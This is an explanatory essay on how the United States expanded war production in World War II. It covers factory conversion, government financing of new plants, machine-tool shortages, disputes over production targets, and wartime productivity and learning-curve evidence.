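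### Why some products were easier than others

Wanek groups military products broadly by whether they were made in old or new factories. Converted factories made most of the trucks, jeeps and small items. Aircraft, tanks and warships needed both old and new plants, and munitions mostly needed new ones. The table divides these groups further and lists the easiest conversions first. It leaves out warships, which came largely from shipyards.

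| Product | What a civilian factory could offer | What it usually lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Almost everything | Sometimes only the right paint |
| Components | General-purpose machines, skilled workers | Experience with finer tolerances |
| Aircraft engines | Engineers, machine shops, mass-production methods | Thousands of special machine tools |
| Tanks | Assembly-line methods or heavy machining, rarely both | Strong buildings, a suitable layout, many machine tools |
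| Airframes | Metalworking skills, capacity to make sections | A large enough hall for final assembly |
| Explosives | Managers | A suitable building, site and equipment |

Trucks come first because the factories, machines and suppliers were already making something very similar. Sources disagree about how similar. EBSCO's entry says that modern military trucks were nothing like the civilian vehicles of 1940 and that factories needed months of retooling to make them. The Office for Emergency Management, however, counted military vehicles as similar to the industry's normal products. A quarter of the industry was already making them by early 1942, and carmakers delivered 2.4 million during the war.

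A buyer could match each component to a factory that already had suitable machines. The British called this "exploding" a product. They laid out the 5,000 different parts of a tank and invited manufacturers to pick the ones they could make. In the United States, a washing-machine maker produced gears for aircraft engines, and eight gas-stove makers pooled their plants to build rudders and tail surfaces. The usual obstacle was tolerance, the amount by which a part may differ from its specified size. The washing-machine maker had to cut and grind its new gears far more precisely than its old ones.

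A converted components plant could also fail for lack of customers. In the fall of 1940 the Air Corps found that a shortage of shock-absorbing struts for landing gear was delaying aircraft production, and the government paid several tool companies to convert to making them. A year later many of the new strut plants were idle, although strut production was still far behind demand. Reed and colleagues report that the aircraft builders preferred to wait for their established suppliers.

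Car companies made three-quarters of all American aircraft engines after the country entered the war, but these engines took much more intricate work than car engines. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compares the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac engine. The Allison's connecting rod, which links a piston to the crankshaft, required 93 operations instead of 25. Its crankshaft required 80 instead of 62, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one. Each additional operation needs machine time, and many need their own machine or fixture, which helps explain why Ford needed so many new tools. The plants Geschelin described were trying to convert with almost no new machine tools, so the extra work also limited their output.

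Tanks combined problems that civilian industries had met only separately. A tank had more than 30,000 parts, some of them large and heavy, and a War Production Board official said its tolerances made a car "as simple a production proposition as a kiddy-car". Locomotive works could machine heavy parts accurately but had never built anything in large numbers. Carmakers knew mass production but lacked experience with such heavy, precise work, and freight-car builders had spacious halls. The Army turned first to the locomotive companies, then to Detroit as its orders grew. Plants operated by car companies made about 47,000 of the country's 88,000 tanks, though that figure includes output from Chrysler's tank factory, which was newly built rather than converted.

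Floor space was the main obstacle for airframes. Final assembly of an aircraft needed 500,000 to 2 million square feet in a hall without low beams or closely spaced columns, and car factories rarely had that much suitable space. They could still make wings, tails and fuselage sections and ship them to an aircraft company for assembly. Ford supplied sections to Douglas, and Chrysler supplied parts to Martin. Airframes rank below tanks in the table because retooling could not enlarge a building, but a carmaker with an unusually large hall might have found them easier.

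Civilian factories were least suited to producing explosives, because almost nothing in them could be used. A machine shop could make the metal parts of a shell, and one maker of cotton-mill machinery did. But making explosives and filling shells with them required special equipment and a site away from town.

The type of company also mattered. James Knowlson, who headed the War Production Board's industry operations, thought that large firms converted most easily. When one stopped making refrigerators, several of its other departments already had war contracts and wanted the space. He worried more about medium-sized companies that made a single product, because they had no other department to take over the factory and often no experience of making anything else.

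### Old factories or new ones?

In October 1941, 62 percent of the defense work that American automotive companies had taken on was due to take place in new plants that the government paid for, and 38 percent in converted car factories. This is the best available figure for the car industry, and it does not support the way people often remember American war production, as the work of peacetime factories that switched from cars and refrigerators to tanks and bombers.

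The figure describes plans made while the companies were still building cars and had reason to keep their own factories out of the program. The halt in car production left them with a great deal of empty floor space. In February 1942 the head of the War Production Board's industry branches told the editors that any further new plants would be "a drop in the bucket" compared with what the country needed. Most additional orders therefore had to go to existing buildings, and the converted share of the industry's war contracts probably rose above 38 percent.

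How far the percentage rose is uncertain. Chrysler's 17 million square feet suggest that arms production filled a very large amount of floor space by the end of the war, though this figure may include buildings put up during the war. But many of the new plants in the October 1941 plans had not yet started production, and their output was still growing in 1943. The Defense Plant Corporation spent $767 million on plants for carmakers, half of its spending on facilities for the War Department. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago as new construction, and a Ford plant in Detroit, licensed by the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, as an existing car factory. Carmakers were therefore using both kinds of plant in 1944, but there is no comparable percentage for that year.

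Carmakers accounted for one-fifth of all American war production by value, according to the publisher's summary of Charles Hyde's history of the industry in the war. If 38 percent of their output came from converted factories, those factories made about 8 percent of the country's war goods. Their share must have been below 20 percent, because carmakers also made war goods in new plants. For converted factories to have produced most of the country's war goods, those in other industries would have had to supply at least another 30 percent of the total.

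Some converted factories contributed a lot. Makers of hardware, jukeboxes and other civilian goods, for example, delivered almost 6.1 million carbines. But explosives, ships and complete aircraft, which made up a large part of the war program, came mainly from new plants or from shipyards and aircraft factories that had never made consumer goods. Converted factories are therefore unlikely to have produced most American war goods, although they probably made most of the trucks and many of the parts for everything else.

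Even officials who were campaigning for conversion did not expect it to supply all the war goods needed. The United States produced about $15 billion worth of war goods in 1941 and aimed for $40 billion in 1942. In a booklet, the Office for Emergency Management cited a study that found the country could convert men and machines that had produced $20 billion worth of goods in 1941. If all of them had switched to war goods and produced the same value, they would have supplied half of the target. The office relied on specially built arms plants, some still under construction, for much of the rest.

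## Building and equipping new plants

By value, the government owned most of the factories that the United States built for the war, although its officials had not planned to. In the summer of 1940, they assumed that private investors would pay, according to *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944), a history written inside the War Production Board. The country seemed to have the resources it needed. In a memo on May 31, 1940, the economist Robert Nathan pointed out that it had idle plants, equipment and workers, and investors had idle money too.

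### Who paid for the factories

Private investment was slow because a war plant might be worthless after the war. In June 1940 Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft. Seven weeks later the Secretary of War testified that the government had signed contracts for only 33. Allen blames both undecided questions in Washington and industry's doubts, many of them about taxes.

A company normally deducts the cost of a factory from its taxable profits over the factory's physical life. If a $10 million plant will last 20 years, the company deducts $500,000 a year. If war orders stop after five years and nobody wants the plant, the company has deducted only $2.5 million. The tax rules of 1940 let it claim the rest as a loss, but only after it had permanently abandoned the plant, and only against that year's profits, which would probably be low. Companies wanted a firm promise of the deductions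 before they built, and wanted to take them while war profits were high.

Leon Henderson and Donald Nelson, who later headed the War Production Board, came up with the solution, as Gropman recounts in *Industrial Mobilization*. A company could deduct the full cost of a defense plant over five years if the government certified the plant as necessary. Congress adopted the scheme in October 1940. In the example above, the annual deduction rises from $500,000 to $2 million, which cuts the company's tax bill by $750,000 a year at a tax rate of 50 percent.

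A company that expected to use the plant in peacetime did even better, because it ended the war with a working factory it had already written off. Officials later limited this advantage. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) reports that only 35 percent of the cost of plants with a clear postwar value qualified for the five-year write-off.

However, a tax deduction can't return the whole cost of a plant. At a 50 percent tax rate, the company still has to recover half of the $10 million from its customers, and it needs the cash up front to build. Few companies would take that risk on a very large plant with no obvious peacetime use.

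The government's other method was to own the plant through the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC). The RFC was a federal lender dating from the Depression. In a typical deal, the armed forces or a civilian war agency asked for a plant, and a manufacturer chose the site, drew up the plans and supervised the work. The DPC paid for the plant, owned it and leased it to the manufacturer, usually with an option to buy it after the war. If the plant had no peacetime use, the government bore the loss.

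This arrangement was also quick. Jesse Jones, who oversaw the RFC, told the *New York Times* in January 1942 that the armed services had to wait for Congress to appropriate money before they could spend it, so they often asked his agencies to step in. American System Now's *creating new industries from scratch* quotes the interview. In about 70 percent of cases, the agency that wanted the plant repaid part of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress later provided the money.

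The DPC owned factories and left the companies that ran them in private hands. American Affairs discusses the DPC as a precedent for the Trump administration's recent investments in companies such as Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, but those deals gave the government shares in the companies themselves.

### How much they spent, and on what

The RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $9.8 billion for war facilities, of which the DPC accounted for almost $9 billion, according to *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* by the RFC's chairman, Charles Henderson (1946). The RFC's share was about half of the more than $18 billion in federal spending on new industrial plant. The Army and Navy paid for most of the rest directly, including the ammunition works.

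PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* states that the DPC disbursed over $9 billion on 2,300 projects. The $9 billion is probably the amount authorized, not the amount spent, because Charles Henderson puts the RFC's investment in the defense plant program at $6.8 billion in June 1945. Repayments by the armed forces may explain part of the difference, however. By the end of the war, the DPC owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity, according to SNAC's archival directory entry *Defense Plant Corporation*.

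Private spending is harder to measure. The federal government financed about two-thirds of new facilities in 1942 and 1943 and a little over a third in 1944, according to the War Production Board, whose count includes roads, housing and hospitals as well as factories. If the two-thirds share held for factories over the whole war, companies added about $9 billion to the government's $18 billion. The government's share varied widely between industries. In aircraft production, it paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expansion and conversion, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

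According to an official Army history cited by the Independent Institute, the war plants added in the three years to the end of 1943 were equivalent to half of American manufacturers' total investment in facilities over the previous two decades.

The table shows what the RFC's money for manufacturing was meant to build.

| Type of plant | Authorized, 1940–1945 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 3,248 |
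| Aluminum and magnesium | 1,351 |
| Steel and pig iron | 1,260 |
| Synthetic rubber | 1,056 |
| Aviation gasoline | 652 |
| Guns, tanks, shells and other ordnance | 502 |
| Shipbuilding | 220 |
| Chemicals | 220 |
| Machine tools | 94 |
| Other | 480 |

Slightly more than half of the money went to plants that produced metals, rubber, fuel, chemicals and minerals. No civilian factory could convert to smelting aluminum. Much of the metal that converted car plants stamped into wing sections in 1943 came from smelters built after 1940, so even output that counts as conversion under the sorting rule depended partly on new plants.

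Machinery and equipment made up 65 percent of the DPC's authorizations, construction 33 percent and land less than 2 percent. A country with plenty of builders and cement could therefore still lack the equipment that accounts for most of a factory's cost.

### From the decision to full output

The table gives approximate dates for four large projects. Chrysler's tank plant stood on farmland outside Detroit. Ford built the Willow Run plant in rural Michigan to make B-24 bombers. The industrialist Henry Kaiser's Oregon Shipbuilding yard in Portland built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel. The synthetic rubber program was a network of plants rather than a single site.

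| Project | Decision | Work began on site | First unit | High output | Site work to first unit | First unit to high output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit tank plant | August 1940 | September 1940 | April 1941 | December 1942 (896 tanks that month) | 7 months | 20 months |
| Willow Run | Early 1941 | April 1941 | September 1942 | Early 1944 (about one bomber an hour) | 17 months | About 18 months |
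| Oregon shipyard | January 1941 | Early 1941 | December 1941 | Late 1942 (over ten ships a month) | About 10 months | About 11 months |
| Synthetic rubber | May 1941 | Later in 1941 | April 1942 | 1944 (753,000 tons that year) | Under a year | About two years |

In all four cases, raising output after the first unit took about as long as building the plant and making that unit, or longer. The whole process took a little under two years at the shipyard, 28 months at the tank plant and about three years for bombers and rubber. Hacker's average of nine months to build a shell-loading plant is therefore a poor guide to how soon a complicated new factory will contribute much to a war effort.

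The meaning of "high output" varies by row. The tank figure is the plant's best month, after Chrysler had switched to the newer Sherman tank. The Army soon cut its tank orders, so the plant never had to keep up that pace. The 20 months therefore include a change of product and an expansion of the original plan, as well as Chrysler's difficulties in learning to build tanks.

Chrysler started quickly because it installed machines at one end of the plant while builders were still working at the other. It delivered its first tanks before the plant was complete, but these were closer to samples than to mass-produced tanks. Mass production began that summer.

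Willow Run was the slowest of the three individual sites. Reed and colleagues count 1,600 machine tools and 7,500 jigs and fixtures there, and Ford had to design many of the fixtures for one aircraft. The plant also had trouble finding and housing enough workers so far from the city. Ford was making parts well before September 1942, but it had completed only a few dozen bombers by the end of that year. By then, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the job of providing the aircraft industry with production capacity was virtually complete. Willow Run shows how long it could take to put new capacity to use.

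The aircraft industry as a whole expanded on a similar scale. Gropman reports that its floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. The number of engine and propeller plants rose from 41 in 1940 to 81 in 1943, and most of the new plants were considerably larger than the old ones. Some of the added floor space may have been in converted factories.

A shipyard needs slipways, cranes and large sheds for cutting and welding steel plate, but fewer precision machines than an aircraft factory. Kaiser's workers laid the first keel in May 1941 and launched the ship in September, while the yard was still growing. Output later rose partly because each ship needed much less labor.

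In May 1941 the government approved four small synthetic rubber plants, and in January 1942 it decided on a program many times larger. One of the small plants, in Akron, Ohio, produced the first rubber that April, by which time Japan had cut off 90 percent of the country's natural rubber supply. The larger program needed some plants to make the chemical ingredients from petroleum or grain alcohol and others to combine them into rubber, so output could rise only as fast as the slowest stage. The War Production Board reports that production rose from 8,000 tons in 1941 to 753,000 in 1944. Reed and colleagues put the country's capability in January 1942 at only 2,500 tons a year, perhaps because they exclude specialty rubbers.

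### The machine-tool shortage

The wait of six to twelve months for machine tools held up new factories as well as converted ones. About 200 firms, most of them small, made the tools. A company with a contract, a finished building and a trained crew could produce nothing until its tools arrived. Gropman reports that when Merrill Meigs surveyed the aircraft industry for the Office of Production Management in 1941, he found that machine tools were the most serious shortage holding back defense production.

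Planners could not work out how many tools the country needed. Reed and colleagues explain that two companies making the same item might order very different tools, because their engineers preferred different methods or wanted to use equipment they already had. Multiplying one plant's tool list by the number of plants therefore gave the wrong total.

Long waits also encouraged hoarding. A company that expected to wait a year had good reason to order tools before it had a firm contract, to order more than it needed, and to keep idle machines instead of selling them. Each choice lengthened the wait for other companies. American investigators who studied the German war economy in 1945 concluded that German manufacturers had hoarded tools too, mainly as protection against inflation.

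Toolmakers were reluctant to expand because their customers buy most heavily when they are building factories and then stop. Their caution proved justified. American output of machine tools rose from $200 million in 1939 to $440 million in 1940, $775 million in 1941 and $1.3 billion in 1942. It was still $1.2 billion in 1943, but fell to $497 million in 1944 because the new factories had been equipped.

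The RFC got around this reluctance with pool orders. It ordered standard machine tools before any manufacturer had asked for them, so toolmakers could buy steel, hire workers and start production with a guaranteed sale. When an aircraft-engine company later needed a lathe, it bought one from the toolmaker, and the RFC canceled that part of its own order. Charles Henderson puts these commitments at about $1.9 billion, almost one and a half times the toolmakers' record output of 1942. The RFC itself had to buy less than $3 million worth of tools. The guarantee cost so little because manufacturers bought nearly all the machines. It would have cost much more if the government had ordered the wrong ones or misjudged the length of the war.

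Toolmakers use machine tools to make machine tools, so a guaranteed sale did not give them the machines they needed to expand. Suppose the toolmakers own 100 machines, which together can produce 100 more each year. They can sell everything from the start, or keep the first year's output and sell everything after that.

| | Sold by end of year 1 | By end of year 2 | By end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
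| Toolmakers sell everything | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Toolmakers keep the first year's output | 0 | 200 | 400 |

The toolmakers double their capacity by keeping the first 100 machines. Their customers get nothing for a year, catch up by the end of the second year and are ahead from then on. More generally, if each machine can make *a* new machines a year, the toolmakers need 1/*a* further years to make up for the output they kept. At half a machine a year, customers would not catch up until the end of the third year. If the toolmakers can't also find the skilled machinists, castings and floor space for the extra machines, keeping them only makes the shortage worse.

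The choice was hard for a government that needed weapons at once, because every tool a toolmaker kept was one fewer for an arms plant. The United States faced it again in the Korean War, when the federal production agency gave toolmakers tools that other customers had ordered. Even so, complaints about shortages were still reaching Congress in late 1951, 18 months after the war began, according to the congressional report *Machine-Tool Shortages*. The shortages affected both small manufacturers and some of the country's largest.

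Money was not the main obstacle to expanding machine-tool production. The RFC directed about three-quarters of the industry's expansion, yet it authorized only $94 million for machine-tool plants, 1 percent of its total for manufacturing. If the remaining quarter cost proportionally as much, the whole expansion cost roughly $125 million. Expanding earlier would have cost little compared with the time it might have saved, but toolmakers had no reason to do so before 1940.

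Companies also got more from the machines they already had. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, used surveys of installed machines to compare American and German metalworking. American output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944. They describe this growth as capital-saving, meaning that output rose faster than the stock of equipment. Extra shifts are one likely reason. Investment in new machines contributed more to growth in Germany. Machine tools were still indispensable for making new products in both countries.

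### The dispute over what was feasible

In January 1942 President Roosevelt announced goals of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for that year, and higher ones for 1943. The Army, the Navy and other agencies added their own programs for ships, ammunition, bases and factories. Nobody had added up the programs beforehand to check whether the economy could carry them all out.

Doing so fell to the Planning Committee of the War Production Board. According to the foreword to its minutes, the committee ran no programs of its own, and its job was to recommend how to keep the parts of the war program in balance. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, had pointed to the country's idle resources in May 1940. Two years later, he and his colleagues argued that the government had planned to use more resources than existed.

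The economist Simon Kuznets, who had developed the first official estimates of American national income, did most of the analysis. He estimated how much the whole economy could produce, subtracted what civilians and essential services needed, and compared the remainder with the cost of the military programs. He also checked whether there would be enough raw materials, industrial equipment and labor. In late summer 1942, he concluded that the 1943 program was well beyond the country's capacity.

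Nathan sent the study to General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply service. Somervell replied scornfully that it ought to be hidden from thoughtful people. He doubted that economists could forecast war production so precisely and did not think they should decide what the armed forces needed. There was also a practical case for setting goals too high. American industry had already done things its own managers had called impossible, and lower targets might have led manufacturers to relax. Reed and colleagues note that the War Production Board later admitted officials had often deliberately inflated requirements in 1942 and 1943 to give manufacturers an incentive.

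Kuznets and Nathan objected that an impossible program does not simply fall short by the same amount everywhere. Suppose a country has enough steel and tools for 80 factories but starts 100. If it divides the materials equally, every factory is four-fifths finished and none produces anything. If each agency takes what it can, the country may end up with tanks but no guns to put in them.

The government started new plants for high-octane gasoline, TNT and synthetic rubber at the same time, although compressor manufacturers could not supply enough for all three. By 1943 construction was taking so much material and labor that it delayed the most urgent projects, including the gasoline, rubber and steel plants. Officials tried and failed to stop nonessential military and civilian building.

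Manpower estimates differed just as widely. For 1943, the War Production Board based its production targets on armed forces of 7.6 million, while some military estimates ran as high as 10.9 million. Taking any of the extra 3.3 million people from factories or farms would have reduced production just as the Army needed more equipment.

At a heated meeting in October 1942, Leon Henderson sided with the economists and suggested that the country might need different Joint Chiefs of Staff if the current ones could not fit their plans to its resources. The next month, the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 program from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

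The economists were probably right. American munitions output in 1944, close to the wartime peak, was $61.3 billion, according to the War Production Board. The 1943 program also covered construction and other purchases, so the totals do not match exactly, but it is hard to see how the country could have delivered all $93 billion a year earlier. But Somervell's high targets may have led to some production that a cautious plan would have missed. Nobody can measure that effect, because every major program had high targets.

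### Plants that stood idle

The country's $38 billion in construction spending from 1940 to 1942, compared with $43 billion worth of military goods, is weaker evidence of overbuilding than it is often taken to be. The federal government spent only about $18 billion on industrial plants in the entire war, so the $38 billion must include much besides arms factories, such as camps, housing and roads. A country that has just begun to rearm should also expect to spend heavily on plants before it has much output. The comparison does show how much steel and labor went into building when the armed forces were short of weapons.

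Better evidence of overbuilding comes from plants that ran below capacity or never opened. The Army built ammunition plants that it used only part of the time. Several new steel facilities were ready at the start of 1944, but the War Production Board decided not to start them. These plants used materials in 1942 that could have gone into weapons, and they produced little or nothing in return.

Light metals are a less clear case. In the week after Pearl Harbor, officials planned enough new magnesium capacity, mainly for incendiary bombs, to bring output to about 49 million pounds a month. The War Production Board later called such plans "fantastically high", but manufacturers reached 42 million pounds in January 1944, or 86 percent of the target. Demand then fell, and the schedule for 1945 was only 7.5 million pounds a month. The planners were roughly right about how much the industry could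 produce, but they overestimated how long the armed forces would want that much.

Aluminum went through a similar cycle. Manufacturers produced 1.8 billion pounds in 1943, about six times the 1939 figure, and then the Army and Navy cut their aircraft schedules. About half of the country's aluminum ingot capacity closed during 1944, although the owners kept most of it ready to restart. In December, after the German counteroffensive, the aircraft companies suddenly needed more aluminum sheet than the mills could supply. The mills had let workers go when orders fell and could not rehire them quickly.

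Spare capacity at one stage of production did not protect against a shortage at the next. Some of the excess was still worth having as insurance, because in 1942 nobody knew how many bombers the country would lose or how long the war would last. A plant that stood idle because the war went better than expected is easier to defend than one that never had the workers, tools or materials to run.

The value of new facilities fell from $21.8 billion in 1942 to $15 billion in 1943 and $9.3 billion in 1944. The War Production Board credited this decline with freeing workers and materials to produce raw materials and munitions. Some of the rise in arms output after 1942 therefore came from the slowdown in construction, as well as from the newly finished plants.

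### How much idle builders helped

When Chrysler broke ground for the tank plant in September 1940, many building workers were still idle or on relief projects, so builders could hire crews without disrupting much other work. Slack therefore contributed to new plants as well as old ones, although under the sorting rule the new plants' output counts as coming from new capacity.

This help was greatest for the earliest plants. Hacker writes that most of the new munitions plants were operating before the United States entered the war, which would mean they were built largely in 1940 and 1941. He may be overstating the share, since he also dates the main phase of plant construction as lasting until the summer of 1942. But the Army certainly started many of its ammunition works early.

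The RFC authorized most of its program after 1941. Charles Henderson's quarterly figures add up to $2.1 billion by the end of that year, 22 percent of the wartime total. The RFC authorized twice as much, $4.2 billion, in the first half of 1942. Most of the aluminum, steel and rubber plants went up after the output gap had closed.

Builders still worked fast in 1942. The value of new facilities that year was more than twice the 1940 figure, although rising prices account for part of the increase. Few builders were idle by then, so the government found most of the labor and materials by stopping other construction, beginning with the ban on nonessential building in October 1941. This suggests that a country near full employment can also build war plants quickly if it is willing to stop other construction.

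Idle resources were never much help with equipment, because toolmakers were busy from the start and steelmakers soon were too. Machinery and equipment accounted for about two-thirds of the DPC's planned spending, so idle resources could speed up only the smaller part of a typical project.

The Chrysler tank plant gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of builders could delay production. Unemployed builders were available in 1940, and the plant produced its first tank seven months after ground-breaking. If builders had been scarce and this stage had taken 14 months, with later stages unchanged, Chrysler would have reached its best month 35 months after the contract instead of 28, a delay of one-quarter. Seven months is a long time for an army waiting for tanks, but the other 28 months would have been needed even with enough builders.

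## Productivity in plants already running

A factory can increase output by making better use of its existing building, machines and staff. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) finds that output per unit of labor and capital (TFP) rose by about 35 percent in the average American aircraft plant during the war. After January 1942, the industry's working hours and floor space grew about 2.5-fold, while aircraft deliveries grew about 3.5-fold. If output is measured by the weight of aircraft rather than their number, TFP rose by roughly 250 percent, because planes became much larger. Which figure is better depends on how many small planes a large one is worth. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether American manufacturing as a whole became more or less productive during the war.

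### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a given airplane in a given plant falls in a regular way as the plant makes more of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), call this Wright's law. As a formula, it is

*c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)*

where *c(n)* is the cost of the *n*th unit, often in hours of labor, and *b* is the speed of learning. Each doubling of the total made so far multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Lafond and colleagues' estimate of *b* for American aircraft, ships and trucks in the war was 0.32, which means that each doubling cut the cost by about 20 percent.

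Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours and each doubling of total output cuts the hours per aircraft by 20%. The second then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000, the 100th about 23,000 and the 200th about 18,000. The gains slow down because each doubling takes longer than the last. A plant making 100 aircraft a month goes from its 100th to its 200th in one month, but needs 16 months to go from its 1,600th to its 3,200th.

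The curve applies to one product, and a plant that switches to another starts near the top of a new one, though some experience carries over. A plant can also lose experience while it keeps making the same product. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that unit costs at a commercial aircraft firm did not always fall as its total output rose, because the firm lost part of what it had learned. Benkard put the loss at about 5 percent a month, which would leave a plant with 54 percent of its experience after a year without production. Staff turnover may be one reason. In wartime aircraft plants, about 4 percent of workers quit every month.

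A curve can fit the records well even if experience did not cause the gains. The plant may have bought better equipment or lowered its standards, or it may have received more orders because it was already efficient.

### What the Liberty shipbuilders learned

The Liberty ship became a standard example of learning by doing because so many yards built the same design. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1999) reports that sixteen yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years, by far the longest production run of any class of ship. Output per worker rose rapidly, and economists credited much of the rise to experience.

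Thompson found in wartime records at the National Archives that the yards had also added a great deal of equipment. In a hypothetical yard, output per worker rises by 60 percent while cranes, welding sets and other capital per worker double. If 1 percent more capital yields a third of a percent more output, a common assumption, the added equipment raises output per worker by 26 percent, leaving a gain of 27 percent from everything else. A researcher who ignored the equipment would attribute the full 60 percent to learning, more than twice the most it could have contributed.

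The yards also gave up some quality. In a 1997 draft on Calship, a large yard, Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. This chance rose with output per worker. Thompson concluded that equipment, lower quality, new production technology and fuller use of capacity explained virtually all of the gain in output per worker.

In the more cautious published version, Thompson (2001) concludes that estimates of learning change when the new data on equipment are included, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. Ilzetzki reports Thompson's simpler estimates of *b* as 0.21 and 0.26, which means each doubling of output cut the labor per ship by 14 to 16 percent. Shipbuilders probably did learn, but the fall in hours per ship overstates how much.

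### Aircraft plants under pressure

Even a study that counts all the equipment can confuse cause and effect, because the government tended to order aircraft from plants it expected to deliver. A production line's productivity in early 1944 was strongly related to the total number of aircraft it had made by May 1945, which suggests that efficient plants gained experience because they were efficient.

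Ilzetzki used monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, with 204 production lines, each making one model at one plant. The plants reported the hours of direct labor that went into the last plane delivered each month, including subcontractors' work, as well as the floor space in use and the hours each shift worked. This makes it possible to distinguish a plant that had found a better method from one that had only added a night shift.

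Changes in military strategy helped isolate the effect of demand. Early orders included many fighters, partly for Britain. After Pearl Harbor the Air Forces wanted more bombers, and later they needed transports for the campaigns in the Pacific and Italy. When the generals wanted more bombers, orders rose at good and bad bomber plants alike. Ilzetzki therefore divided aircraft into six broad types, predicted each line's orders from the output of the same type on all other lines, and tested whether productivity then grew faster on lines whose type was in demand. This method would fail if, for example, the generals had ordered more bombers because they expected bomber plants to improve quickly. But official reports from the time attribute such changes to combat experience and military needs.

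In the published results, a 1 percent increase in demand raised total factor productivity by about 0.5 percent after 12 months. Alternative versions of the calculation give 0.38 to 0.55 percent. At the 0.5 percent rate, a plant that receives 10 percent more orders and is still filling them a year later needs only about 5 percent more labor and capital.

The result depends heavily on the method. A direct comparison of orders and later TFP shows almost no relationship (0.015 percent), possibly because officials tried to send extra orders to places with spare workers, where the plants may have been less productive. If so, the direct comparison understates the effect of demand.

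The effect was larger in plants that had less room to expand. Ilzetzki measured each plant's utilization by comparing its working hours with the maximum it could have reached by running a full first-shift crew around the clock. By the end of 1942 the median plant was at 52 percent of this maximum, against about 35 percent in peacetime. A 1 percent increase in demand raised TFP by 0.27 percent in plants that began the war below median utilization and by 0.50 percent in plants above it. These figures come from a separate calculation, so they need not average out to the overall 0.5. The contrast is less certain when the comparison uses each plant's utilization a year earlier instead of at the start of the war.

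Plants with spare capacity met new orders partly by using it. A better method was worth more to plants already running long hours, because it could save them overtime pay. Suppose a new layout costs $600,000 and saves 500,000 hours of work. It saves $500,000 if those hours would have been paid at a regular wage of $1 and $750,000 if they would have been paid at an overtime rate of $1.50, so it pays for itself only when it replaces overtime. But the government reimbursed most aircraft makers' costs, so overtime pay may have mattered less to them than delivery schedules they could not meet by hiring more workers.

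After February 1942, the production workforce at Boeing's Seattle plant stayed at around 17,000 because the plant lost workers as fast as it could hire them. The workforce also became less experienced, as many skilled craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors and their replacements often stayed only a year or two. Yet output per hour on the B-17 bomber rose by 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. Capital per worker rose by 60 percent, which explains only a small part of this gain. The plant also improved its organization. It divided assembly into many small sections so that more people could work on one plane without getting in each other's way, and it replaced its central store of finished parts with small bins that held eight to ten days' supply.

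Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for similar changes across the industry. Nearly half of the plants had adopted mass-production methods by the end of the war. One Baltimore plant used a conveyor line to halve the labor in some subassemblies. Plants that had produced more were more likely to adopt these methods a year later, but only if they had started the war at high utilization. This evidence is weaker than the productivity results because newspapers may have written more about busy plants.

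Constrained plants, unlike the others, also sent more work to outside workshops when demand rose. In the median plant, the share of hours worked in these feeder shops grew from 10 to 30 percent during the war. Some executives thought supervising subcontractors was more trouble than it was worth, but outsourcing did let the plants reach more workers, since many of the shops were in small towns far from the crowded factories. For the country as a whole, that part of the gain came from drawing on a labor reserve or diverting workers from other jobs, rather than from higher productivity.

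Plants also lost capacity to absenteeism. The median plant lost about 5 percent of its working hours this way in early 1943 and 7 percent by the end of the year. On the day after Christmas, 26 percent of Boeing's employees stayed away. Companies tried childcare, buses, visiting nurses and prizes for perfect attendance. At North American's bomber plant in Kansas City, absenteeism fell from 8.2 percent in January 1943 to 3.2 percent by 1945, after managers gave workers an extra day off and other incentives. Across the industry, absenteeism rose less after a surge in orders at plants with long working weeks, perhaps because their managers had to deal with it. Better attendance raises a plant's output, but not necessarily its output per hour worked.

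When orders fall, a plant keeps at least some of its experience but loses the advantages of making many planes at once. Ilzetzki could not cleanly separate these two sources of the overall gain because plants with large current orders usually also had large past output. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain would have lasted if orders had fallen.

### Why manufacturing as a whole did worse

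While aircraft plants were improving, American manufacturing productivity fell. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) in the sector declined by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, so that by 1944 the same labor and capital produced about a tenth less than in 1941. TFP had risen by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941.

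In Field's account, the main cause was the sudden and temporary change in what factories made. Firms switched from products they had made for years to ones that they, and often everyone else, had little idea how to make in quantity. While a factory was retooling, its machines and many of its staff still counted as inputs even though they produced nothing.

Shortages made this worse, because an assembly line that lacks one part has to stop, however skilled its workers are. The United States went from an economy of surpluses to one of shortages in 1942, partly because Japan had cut off supplies such as rubber. Firms hoarded materials, just as they hoarded machine tools.

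The timing fits this explanation. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) quotes Field as saying that productivity dropped sharply in 1942, when most conversions took place, and partly recovered in 1943 as plants gained experience. Productivity fell again in 1944, when the armed forces changed many of their products a second time.

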